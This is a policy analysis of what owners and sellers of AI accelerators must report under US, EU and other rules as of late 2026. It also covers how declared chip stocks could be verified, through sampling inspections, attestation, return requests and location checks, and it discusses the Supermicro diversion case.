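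States under comprehensive nuclear safeguards agreements must report changes in their stocks of nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. No international body receives such reports for chips, and holding chips without declaring them usually breaks no rule. An outside observer therefore has to estimate the size of a chip stock, while a nuclear inspector can start from reported figures.

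## What must holders and sellers report, and what goes unreported?

Nuclear inspectors start from the stocks that states declare. But as of December 2026, US law has no general requirement that owners of AI accelerators declare how many they have. Most existing reporting duties apply to sellers when chips leave the country or change hands abroad, so officials collect shipment records but rarely counts of stock.

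| Duty in December 2026 | Who reports | Who receives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence application | Exporter | BIS | A planned shipment, its buyer and its purpose |
| Electronic export filing | Exporter | US government agencies | A shipment leaving the United States |
| Record-keeping | Parties to the export | Officials who ask | Contracts, invoices and shipping papers |
| Monthly report | Supplier | BIS | Chips sent to US-headquartered buyers in five countries |
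| Recommender-system report | Supplier | BIS | Computing power that a data centre provides to certain Chinese and other customers |
| Company accounts | Listed companies, and private ones in some countries | The public | The value of equipment, seldom the number of chips |

### US licences and records

Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). They also needed one for any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A licence application describes a planned export, so BIS may have records of chips that never shipped. The electronic export filing is better evidence of what left the country.

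Exporters must keep records of each transaction for five years. Avellar and Grunewald point out that this duty does not cover inventory logs. BIS can demand an old invoice, but the customer generally doesn't have to keep a list of the chips in its warehouse.

Until November, one programme did require such a list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, the data centres had to keep inventory logs and report to the bureau twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald. An approved company also had to certify its intended use before the first export, and could move chips within a country only to another of its own approved sites (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

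BIS's November rule abolished this Data Center Validated End User programme, which imposed the inventory duty, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms. Avellar and Grunewald had suggested extending that duty to other holders. An older, general programme for trusted buyers survives.

The licensing policy for chip exports to China produces a little information about US sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Pillsbury gives the limits as a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The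 policy also limits a product's sales to China to half its US volume, so an applicant has to add up its US sales, but the total doesn't identify the buyers.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence if they know that a foreign data centre gives companies from China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) stresses that the rule applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. US companies' foreign data centres are not exempt.

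A supplier must ask the data centre how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. The supplier must keep the answers and be able to produce them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier first resolves the doubt, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A supplier that ships without a licence must also warn the recipient that a later change of use may need a licence.

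The supplier has to look beyond the data centre's direct customers, because a British company that rents chips there to train a model for a Chinese company can bring the site under the rule. But the supplier keeps most of this information, and BIS sees it only on request or when someone applies for a licence.

Data centres that already serve restricted customers on this scale must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. Their applications could give BIS its first systematic view of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule applies this deadline to a "significant volume" of computing power without defining the term, though 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess.

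It's also unclear whose computing power counts towards the limit. Katten describes access for a single restricted-country company, whereas WilmerHale describes the access that such companies receive at a site. If two unrelated Chinese customers each rent the equivalent of 500 H100s from one data centre, the site is over the limit if BIS adds their computing power together, but neither customer triggers the requirement if BIS counts them separately.

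WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule. The agency previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. If a court agreed with WilmerHale, BIS might lose the reports on rented computing power but keep those on shipments.

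Suppliers must report the most detail on shipments to US-headquartered buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. These shipments are exempt from the new licence requirement for those countries, but the supplier must report them to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report covers the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review.

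An official could use these reports to add up the chips delivered to an American cloud company in Malaysia across all its subsidiaries. But the listed contents don't include serial numbers or later updates, so the supplier's reports would look the same whether the company installed all the chips or stored half of them.

Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, is exempt from the licence requirement if the supplier reports to BIS who the customer is, how much it receives and what checks the supplier made. Katten warns that the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by requiring operators that serve these systems to get a licence after 90 days.

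### Company accounts

A listed company publishes the value of its equipment, and usually its large purchase commitments, but it does not have to report how many chips it holds. US companies often include equipment that is not yet in service under "construction in progress", alongside unfinished buildings. A $5 billion increase under that heading could therefore be stored racks, unfinished buildings, or both. Outsiders cannot tell how much of each it includes unless the company chooses to publish a breakdown.

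A private company's reporting duties depend on where it is registered. Megaspeed's filings showed how quickly its assets were growing, but a private company registered in Delaware would not have had to publish accounts.

Borrowing also leaves a record. Reuters learned of equipment linked to Megaspeed's former chief executive from a Chinese central bank financing register. US states keep public registers of lenders' claims on business property, and these can name GPUs as collateral. But many entries list only "all assets", and a company that pays cash does not appear.

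### Duties in other countries

The European Union requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their installed power, floor area and electricity consumption each year, with an exemption for defence sites. That threshold is equivalent to about 340 H100s and is far below the 10 megawatts at which satellites reliably detect a data centre. But operators don't have to report how many chips they hold, and the rule doesn't cover a warehouse of unplugged servers because it isn't a data centre. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but these notifications don't show who owns the chips used.

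Taiwan and Singapore require permits to export strategic goods, and both have investigated people over AI server shipments. The permits cover only exports, so a company that buys servers and keeps them in the country declares nothing under them. Chinese officials decide on large imports of H200s, so they learn who wants the chips, but they do not publish the approvals, and smuggled chips bypass the process.

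Malaysia may soon go further. It already requires permits for exports of high-performance US chips, and in November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An official with both figures could estimate how many of the imported chips were running.

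For example, 50,000 B300s need about 113 megawatts at full power by Epoch's figures. Data centres typically average 60–80% of capacity, so those chips should draw 68 to 90 megawatts. If the operator reported an average of only 40 megawatts, roughly half the chips would probably be idle or somewhere else. The calculation is less reliable if the operator has several kinds of chip. The minister's announcement is also not yet a working reporting system.

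None of these governments appears to require the owner of an idle stock to declare it.

### Earlier US attempts

The United States briefly required domestic holders to report large computing clusters. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one to tell the government its location and total computing power. The provisional threshold was 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s counting 16-bit operations or 50,000 counting 8-bit ones. In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

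Even that order would probably have missed a stock of idle accelerators, because it defined a cluster as machines in one data centre joined by fast network links, and servers stored in crates are not networked. An owner with 40,000 H100s at each of three unconnected sites would also have stayed below the limit.

The diffusion rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in January 2025, would have required licences worldwide and limited the total computing power that companies could send to many countries. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates among these countries. The usual limit for each country through 2027 would have been 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. A company with special approval could have received more than six times that amount.

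To apply these limits, BIS would have needed a running total for each country. The total would have counted exports, so it would not have fallen when an owner scrapped old chips. It would also have left out small orders, which together could have amounted to many chips. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) puts the exemption at 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s.

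Another part of the diffusion rule did depend on holdings. Cloud companies with the broadest approval would have had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7% in any other single country. To prove they met these limits, they would have had to count the chips they owned, including those at home. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

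The withdrawal left a gap in the records because, for about a year, some exporters believed they could supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries without a licence. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that a requirement dating from 2023 still covered those sales, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had gone to such companies by then.

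The Chip Security Act would require exported accelerators to support location verification and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. It was still a bill in March 2026 and does not appear to have become law since. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Gaps in the records

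Purchases inside the United States are the largest reporting gap, because export rules apply only when someone sends the chips abroad. Amazon could take delivery of $3 billion of racks a month for its US sites without reporting how many it received or whether they were running. If the racks came from a foreign factory, US customs would have import declarations, but those record the racks under broad product codes.

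Investigators can lose track of hardware once it is resold, even if the first seller kept perfect records. Gigabyte matched the rack found in Shanghai to a sale to a Malaysian customer, but could not tell from its own records what happened next. The new licence requirement also covers later transfers within the five listed countries, but it will help only if resellers apply for licences or keep papers that investigators can obtain.

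Private holders can go unnoticed because they have no shareholders to inform. An investment firm that bought 20,000 GPUs with its own money and stored them in Texas would publish no accounts and file no export papers. A reporter might still hear about the purchase from a supplier, but no public record would confirm it.

Holdings split among affiliates are hard to add up even when each company reports accurately. After Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries reportedly kept receiving large shipments. BIS tried to address the wider problem in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule that November as part of trade talks with China (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). The suspension's new end date is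 10 January 2027, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). Until then, a listed company's subsidiary faces those restrictions only if BIS lists it too.

Cumulative shipments can be a poor guide to current stock. If a cloud company received 40,000 chips over three years, sold 10,000 and scrapped 5,000, it would have 25,000 left, but the export records would still add up to 40,000. An official might then mistake ordinary turnover for diversion. One supplier's records can also understate the company's stock, because they leave out chips it bought from someone else.

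### Gaming and workstation cards

The control threshold excludes many slower products that can still do AI work. Chinese technology companies bought a million or more Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs in a single year, mostly the RTX Pro 6000D, the RTX Pro 5000 and the RTX 5090, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware. The buyers had an ordinary reason, since Chinese factories were expected to make about 3.5 million AI chips while demand exceeded 5 million.

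The newspaper's sources said the cards complied with US controls, but this is doubtful for the RTX 5090. At its launch in 2025, the card was too fast to be sold freely in China, and Nvidia made a slower version, the RTX 5090 D, for that market. Some of the cards purchased may therefore have been the slower version or have come through unofficial channels.

For cards of this kind, the main control line is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, about 30% of an H100's. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s by October 2026. If each card is just below the line, those orders would total roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch estimated that all Chinese customers together held about 1.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

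That comparison exaggerates what the cards can do. Many are slower than the limit, and they lack the fast links that let data-centre GPUs train a large model together. The orders may also never be delivered. But even if only a third of the RTX Pro 5500s arrived and each ran at half the permitted speed, they would add 150,000 H100e, about as much as the million H20s the same companies had gathered by April 2025.

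A gaming card usually reaches its owner through a distributor and a shop, so nobody has to ask what it is for. High prices are only a vague sign of stockpiling. The RTX 5090 had a list price of $1,999 but cost at least $7,199 by the time of the report, when only three resellers still had it. Nvidia had reportedly stopped making the card, so the price would probably have risen even without stockpiling.

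### The case for reporting holdings

Scher and colleagues want governments to make reporting compulsory because outside observation cannot find the small clusters that their proposed agreement would ban. Avellar and Grunewald give a narrower reason, that inspectors cannot tell whether chips are missing from a site without a record of which chips should be there. A holder's report would also cover several gaps at once, because it would include chips from domestic sellers, resellers and subsidiaries alike.

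Fairly few companies could be affected. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 3.36 million H100e to owners outside the named companies and China at the end of 2025, so at most 336 of those owners could have had 10,000 H100e or more. With a reporting threshold of 1,000 H100e, the maximum would be 3,360. Both maximums rise as the world's stock grows, but a tax office could handle even the larger number, though an agency with as few staff as BIS perhaps could not.

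Official estimates tend to understate the work such duties involve. When BIS removed three chip factories in China from its list of trusted buyers in 2025, it expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year and 495 hours of extra work, according to PolicyRisk. That is about half an hour per application, which is hardly enough time to investigate who owns a customer. Holland & Knight expect the November rule to place a "significant new compliance burden" on companies throughout the supply chain.

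Some of that work would make a holdings report easier to produce. Katten advises data centres to track the computing power allocated to each group of related customers, and lenders to add export checks before they finance a project. A company that follows this advice will already have most of the information a quarterly report would require about its running chips, but it would still have to count those in storage.

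The chip industry and the Trump administration have opposed other obligations in this area. The administration called the 2023 executive order's requirements unnecessarily burdensome when it explained why it had revoked the order. Nvidia called the diffusion rule a "regulatory morass". John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the Chip Security Act's "untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) and warned that the bill could damage trust in US chips. His technical objection does not apply to written reports of chip stocks, but his concern about trust might, since foreign customers may not want Washington to know how many chips they have.

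Confidentiality is a more serious concern than paperwork. A rival that saw a cloud company's chip stock and construction dates could work out when that company would be able to serve a large customer. A list of addresses would also help thieves, foreign intelligence services and, in a war, anyone choosing targets. A leak is a real risk, because hackers linked to China broke into the US commerce secretary's email account in 2023.

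A government could reduce this risk by collecting less information. Holders might report the number, type and region of their chips, and show inspectors addresses and serial numbers only on request. The government could publish only totals, as commodity regulators do with traders' positions. Officials could then identify hoarders, while outsiders would learn only the size of the country's idle stock.

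Whether that is worth the cost depends on the purpose. Better records of resales in a few countries would probably do more to stop diversion to China than a census of US data centres would. To enforce an international limit on training, a government would also need to know about domestic stocks, because chips that never cross a border could be used to break the limit. A reporting threshold near 10,000 H100e, counting both stored and running chips across a parent company and all its subsidiaries, would exempt most businesses.

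## How can a declared holding be checked?

Suppose a company declares 10,000 accelerators and gives a serial number and an address for each. An inspector would have to find out whether the chips are at those addresses, whether they work, and whether they are the chips the company bought. Even if every chip passed, the inspection would not reveal chips the company left out of its declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats checking declared computing and ruling out hidden collections of chips as separate tasks.

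Avellar and Grunewald describe six location checks that they think the US government could introduce within about a year. They rate how hard each check would be to evade for state-linked buyers, companies using intermediaries, and brokers who supply banned customers. They base these ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

| Check | What a pass shows | Does it work on chips in storage? | Effectiveness rating |
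|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | A chip's paperwork agrees from factory to holder | Yes, but only on paper | Low |
| On-site inspection | The inspected chips were there that day | Yes, if inspectors can open the crates | High |
| Fixed cameras | Nobody has moved the equipment since the cameras went in | Yes, once someone has checked the contents | Medium |
| Video walkthrough | Staff can show the chips an auditor asks for | Yes, if they unpack them | Medium |
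| Random return request | The holder can produce a chosen chip within a day or two | Yes | High |
| Timed replies | A running chip is within a certain distance of a known server | No | High |

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors rarely need to examine a whole holding. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and an inspector picks *n* at random, the chance that all *n* are present is about (1 − *f*)^*n*. To find at least one missing chip with probability *p*, the inspector therefore needs:

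*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

| Share of chips missing | Checks for 90% detection | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the holding. If 1% of the chips are missing, 299 checks give a 95% chance of detecting a missing chip, whether the holding has 100,000 chips or 10 million. Very small holdings need fewer checks because each check covers a noticeable share of the stock. If five chips are missing out of 100, an inspector needs 45 checks for the same chance of detection, compared with 59 for a large holding with 5% missing.

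A fixed number of missing chips is harder to find in a larger stock. Ten thousand chips are 1% of a million but only 0.1% of 10 million, so finding the loss takes ten times as many checks. Even an inspector who checks 299 chips out of a million and finds them all can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10,000 are missing.

CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) applied the same formula to exported chips. It calculated that, for a stock of one million chips, 229 inspections would give 90% confidence of detecting that 10,000 were missing. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips.

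Six months is slow compared with the roughly seven weeks a holder might need to install 10,000 idle H100s and train a model on them. Repeating all 229 every seven weeks would mean about 1,700 inspections a year.

### Choosing the sample

The formula works only if a missing chip is as likely to be chosen as any other. An inspector who picks chips from the racks can never pick a missing one, so every check will pass no matter how many are gone. The sample therefore has to come from the seller's list of serial numbers. The holder then has to produce each chip selected, which may include missing ones.

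An inspector needs only a few checks to detect a large gap, as the Megaspeed case shows. If 50,000 of the company's 136,000 recorded GPUs were missing from its declared sites, seven serial numbers drawn at random from the sellers' lists would have a 96% chance of including at least one missing GPU. The inspector would still have to find out whether the company had lawfully sold that GPU or stored it elsewhere. Estimating the missing share to within five percentage points, or around 6,800 GPUs, would take about 400 checks.

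Inspectors should also pick chips from the racks and look them up in the records. This might reveal an undeclared reserve, but only in a building that the inspectors have entered. Checking from the records to the racks finds declared chips that are missing. Financial auditors check in both directions when they count stock.

Out-of-date records can make an honest holder fail a check. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If a holder's list were one year behind on such replacements, a sample of 299 chips would include at least one missing one about 74% of the time.

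Inspectors could allow for this by tolerating up to three absent chips. They would then wrongly suspect only about 5% of such holders, but their chance of catching one with a further 1% of its chips missing would fall to about 63%. Requiring holders to update the list whenever they replace a chip would be a better solution.

### The Supermicro case

Even a well-chosen sample fails if the inspector cannot recognise a fake. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China: Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025.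 Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, with the combined computing power of about 141,000 H100s. It assumes that between half and all of the servers, by value, were diverted.

The prosecutors also allege that the conspirators showed non-working replicas to Supermicro's own auditors and to US government inspectors after the real servers had gone to China.

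Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 (Fortune, 2026). The delay came after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) explains that the company's response could produce documents that matter to his defence.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is due in September 2027, and Chang remains a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Sun's plea does not prove the charges against the other two. Supermicro (2026) said that it was not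 a defendant, had put its two employees on leave and had ended its relationship with Sun.

If the allegations are true, the inspectors' difficulty was not the size of the sample. With half of the chips gone, five random checks would have had a 97% chance of selecting at least one missing chip. But if each check recognises a replacement only with probability *d*, the chance of finding nothing becomes:

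(1 − *f* × *d*)^*n*

The number of checks an inspector needs depends on *d*, the probability that checking a missing chip reveals that it is missing. If 37% of the chips are missing, a 95% chance of detecting the shortfall takes seven checks when *d* is 1, 15 when *d* is 0.5, and 80 when *d* is 0.1. If the method can't distinguish a replica from a working server, *d* is zero and no number of checks will reveal the shortfall.

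A check must establish that a chip works and is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a first screening and cryptographic attestation for confirmation. Advanced AI chips each contain a unique secret key. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. An old signature won't match the new number, and a replica without the key can't produce a valid one. A short calculation at full speed would also show that the chip performs as it should.

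### Testing chips in a warehouse

Attestation requires the chips to be powered on, which complicates inspecting those in storage. A server with eight H100s draws about 12 kilowatts by Epoch's estimate, which many warehouses could supply for a short test. A full GB300 rack can need more than ten times that much power, plus liquid cooling, so inspectors would probably have to choose a single tray from the rack and run it on a test bench, perhaps at a nearby data centre.

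Inspectors could screen the rest of the equipment with less effort. Avellar and Grunewald recommend probing equipment to see whether it works and checking labels for signs of tampering. Inspectors should also verify the identity of the company's representatives, using credentials supplied before the visit.

Even without a list of serial numbers, a visitor can check whether a site is large enough to hold the GPUs a company claims to have there. Storing 50,000 GPUs in racks of 72 would take about 1,500 square metres, including packaging and aisles. If the declared storeroom had only 300 square metres, most of the GPUs would have to be somewhere else. Older chips in eight-GPU servers take up more room, so this calculation underestimates the space they need.

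Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but would reserve it for high-risk exports because it is expensive and intrusive. The Supermicro allegations suggest that this rating is fair only if inspectors test the hardware. Counting boxes and reading labels alone provides much weaker evidence.

### Documents and cameras

Tracing documents costs less than visiting a site. An auditor chooses a chip at random and follows it from the manufacturer to the final site by comparing the licence, purchase order and invoice with the carrier's tracking data and the recipient's warehouse log. The warehouse log makes the method usable for chips in storage, but it only establishes that a chip arrived, and the holder may have moved it since.

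Documents can also be false, and tracing may stop when a foreign reseller refuses to open its records. Avellar and Grunewald therefore see tracing mainly as a way to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to banned customers.

Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing cloud companies' billing and usage records to find out how much computing each customer received. The same records could help test a declared holding. A company that declares 10,000 chips should have about 21.9 million chip-hours available in a quarter. If it billed customers for 14 million, it rented out about 6,400 chips on average. The other 3,600 or so might be idle, reserved for the company's own work, awaiting repair or missing.

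Video checks let an auditor see a site without travelling to it. In a walkthrough, the holder's staff carry a camera and follow the auditor's instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Unpredictable requests make it harder for the holder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video. For chips in storage, staff would have to unpack the crates the auditor chose, and video alone could not show that a server worked.

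Fixed cameras may suit a warehouse better than a data centre, because technicians move equipment around a working data centre all the time, while a sealed stockpile should stay where it is. Nuclear inspectors use cameras in tamper-indicating housings for a similar purpose. Avellar and Grunewald describe combining cameras with a "laser curtain", a scanner that detects anything crossing a virtual boundary around the guarded items. They propose that each camera watch at least one other, so that tampering with one would appear on another's footage.

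Monitoring a sealed room with cameras depends on a reliable first inspection, because cameras can't identify what is inside a crate. If inspectors tested a random sample and then sealed the room, the cameras could show that the stock had not changed. The holder would accept this monitoring only if it did not expect to need the chips soon, or if inspectors could arrive quickly whenever it wanted to remove some.

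### Return requests

The government could check a declared holding by having some of the chips sent in, rather than sending inspectors to them. Under the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald describe, BIS would choose serial numbers and require the holders to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chips for tampering, compare them with the records and send them back.

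Return requests work for chips in storage, and removing a chip from a crate may be easier than removing one from a running server. The holder has to find the requested chip, so an inspector does not need to know which warehouse contains it.

Meeting the short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. This is weaker evidence than seeing the chip on site, because a holder might bring back a few missing chips in time. CNAS assumes that sending chips from China or Russia within the deadline would be impractical or easy to notice. Carriers' records of the parcel's origin would add some protection. Embassy staff would still need to test the chips, since a return request is as vulnerable to a convincing replica as an inspection is.

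Removing chips for sampling should cause little disruption. A data centre with 2,000 GPUs already replaces nine a year at the rate measured in the supercomputing study, and sampling at CNAS's rate would remove one more. BIS could also lend holders controlled chips from a reserve while their own were away.

Shipping GPUs for testing seemed easier in 2023, when CNAS estimated that sending one within a continent would cost $50. In Nvidia's GB300 racks, several GPUs share a tray with processors and cooling parts, so the holder may have to send a much larger piece of equipment. Taking it to a nearby test site might be more practical than mailing it.

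### Timed replies and the storage blind spot

Location verification by timed replies works without moving the chip or visiting it. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its reply with its secret key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the chip's distance:

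maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in a vacuum. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a message and receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by fibre and 1,500 kilometres by any route. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip cannot be in a data centre in China.

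A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the message may have taken an indirect route through a busy network. Engineers can reduce this ambiguity by placing more landmarks near likely data centres. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a holder could still manipulate the timings or take control of a landmark, so a system that relies on typical internet delays is weaker than one based on the strict physical limit.

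The method is cheap for a company of Nvidia's size. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. At its latest rate of revenue, Nvidia takes in the higher annual figure in about 15 minutes. Researchers have made a rudimentary version for the H100.

But the chip has to be installed, switched on and connected to a network before it can reply. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a diversion in transit would go undetected. For the same reason, the check can't detect idle chips stored in a warehouse.

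A list of chips that have never replied could still be useful, although it would not show where they are. Suppose a seller shipped 60,000 GPUs in March and 15,000 had not replied by December. Nine months is well beyond CoreWeave's lag of up to one quarter, so officials could ask the buyer for an explanation and draw a sample of the 15,000 for return requests. They would need to exclude chips in air-gapped data centres, which can't reply to outside servers.

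Checking for replies from chips only works if the seller's records show which chips should be replying and when they were delivered. Without those dates, a chip that arrived last week looks the same as one that has been in storage for a year. Chips that stop replying create a similar problem, because the holder might have switched them off, broken them, stored them or sent them abroad.

### Voluntary or compulsory?

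Nvidia is developing software that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, and customers can choose whether to use it. A cloud company might use it to manage its equipment or reassure its suppliers, but someone hiding a stockpile has reason to decline.

Refusal to use voluntary software would be a useful signal of hoarding only if almost all honest holders used it. Suppose that five of 1,000 holders are secretly building a reserve and that none of the five uses the software. If 90% of the honest holders use it, about 105 holders do not, and only 5% of those are hoarders. If 99.5% of the honest holders use it, about ten holders do not, and half of those are hoarders.

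The proposed Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification for exported accelerators. Nvidia has opposed compulsory controls built into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches (which let someone disable a chip remotely) and backdoors (which give hidden access to it) would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. The Semiconductor Industry Association has objected to the bill over feasibility and foreign customers' trust.

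Supporters can answer part of the security objection, because a location check requires a secret key, a signed reply and a clock at the landmark, but not the ability to disable a chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose limiting the connection between the location software and the rest of the chip. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, since any software that answers outside messages might contain a flaw. Better engineering also cannot settle the political concern that a government could later demand more intrusive functions.

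The feasibility objection looks weaker now that researchers have built a working prototype and Nvidia is developing a product on the same principle. The bill would also require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when it becomes law. But the prototype does not show that the method would withstand a determined holder's attempts to defeat it across millions of chips.

Trust may be the hardest problem. Nvidia or an independent body could run the landmarks and report only chips that failed a check, but some foreign buyers would still worry about American surveillance. They might prefer return requests, which need no extra software on the chip, or buy chips from another country.

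Even compulsory software would not check chips stored in a warehouse, so a law aimed at stockpiles would also have to require holders to present those chips on request.

### Who would do the checking?

According to CNAS, BIS carried out about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021 across all the goods it controls, about nine-tenths of them after shipment. Under CNAS's sampling plan, a stock of 10 million exported accelerators would require about 5,000 inspections a year, five times the 2021 total.

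CNAS estimated that a mail-in programme would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000. Nearly all of this is fixed cost, mostly the salaries of three central staff and one person at each of 30 offices abroad. The average cost per inspection would therefore fall from about $22,000 to $2,400. A pilot using the agency's existing inspectors might cost less than $1 million.

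These estimates are from 2023. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise fake chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

BIS may get more money. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for the 2027 financial year. CNAS described a programme costing $10 million to $12 million as about 5% of BIS's 2023 budget, which implies that budget was $200 million to $240 million. Avellar and Grunewald think that even $450 million would leave the agency with fewer resources than its work requires.

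They would therefore have private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the checking. No such accreditation system exists yet. It would need to deal with a conflict of interest, since an auditor whom the holder chooses and pays may hesitate to report a problem for fear of losing the contract. BIS could reduce this conflict by assigning the auditors itself and drawing the sample of serial numbers to check, without telling the holder in advance.

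### A registry for new and existing chips

Most of these checks need a chip registry, a central record of serial numbers, owners and locations. CNAS proposed building one by requiring exporters to report their sales under licences that BIS would normally approve. Owners would then have to report any chip they resold, lost or destroyed. Every two weeks, BIS would draw a random sample for inspection.

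The manufacturer can enter each new chip's serial number in a registry before the first sale. Millions of accelerators have already passed through several owners, so the registry's operator would have to reconstruct their history. Designers and server assemblers could supply their old shipping lists, as Gigabyte did for one rack found in Shanghai. The government could then require current holders to declare the serial numbers they have.

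Suppose the sellers' lists contain 10 million serial numbers and holders claim 9.4 million. About 135,000 of the other 600,000 chips would have failed in three years, at a replacement rate of 0.45% a year. The rest might belong to owners who ignored the rule, owners beyond the government's reach or people deliberately hiding them.

That remainder would be much more useful than the unattributed residual in today's ownership estimates, because it would consist of specific chips with known first buyers and shipping dates. If 40,000 unclaimed serial numbers came from sales to one cloud company, investigators would know whose records to request. If they were spread across thousands of buyers, scrapped equipment and poor paperwork would be more likely explanations.

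Comparing declarations could also expose mistakes and fakes. If two holders claim the same serial number, at least one must be wrong. If a holder declares a chip that the seller sent to someone else, officials can ask for proof of the resale.

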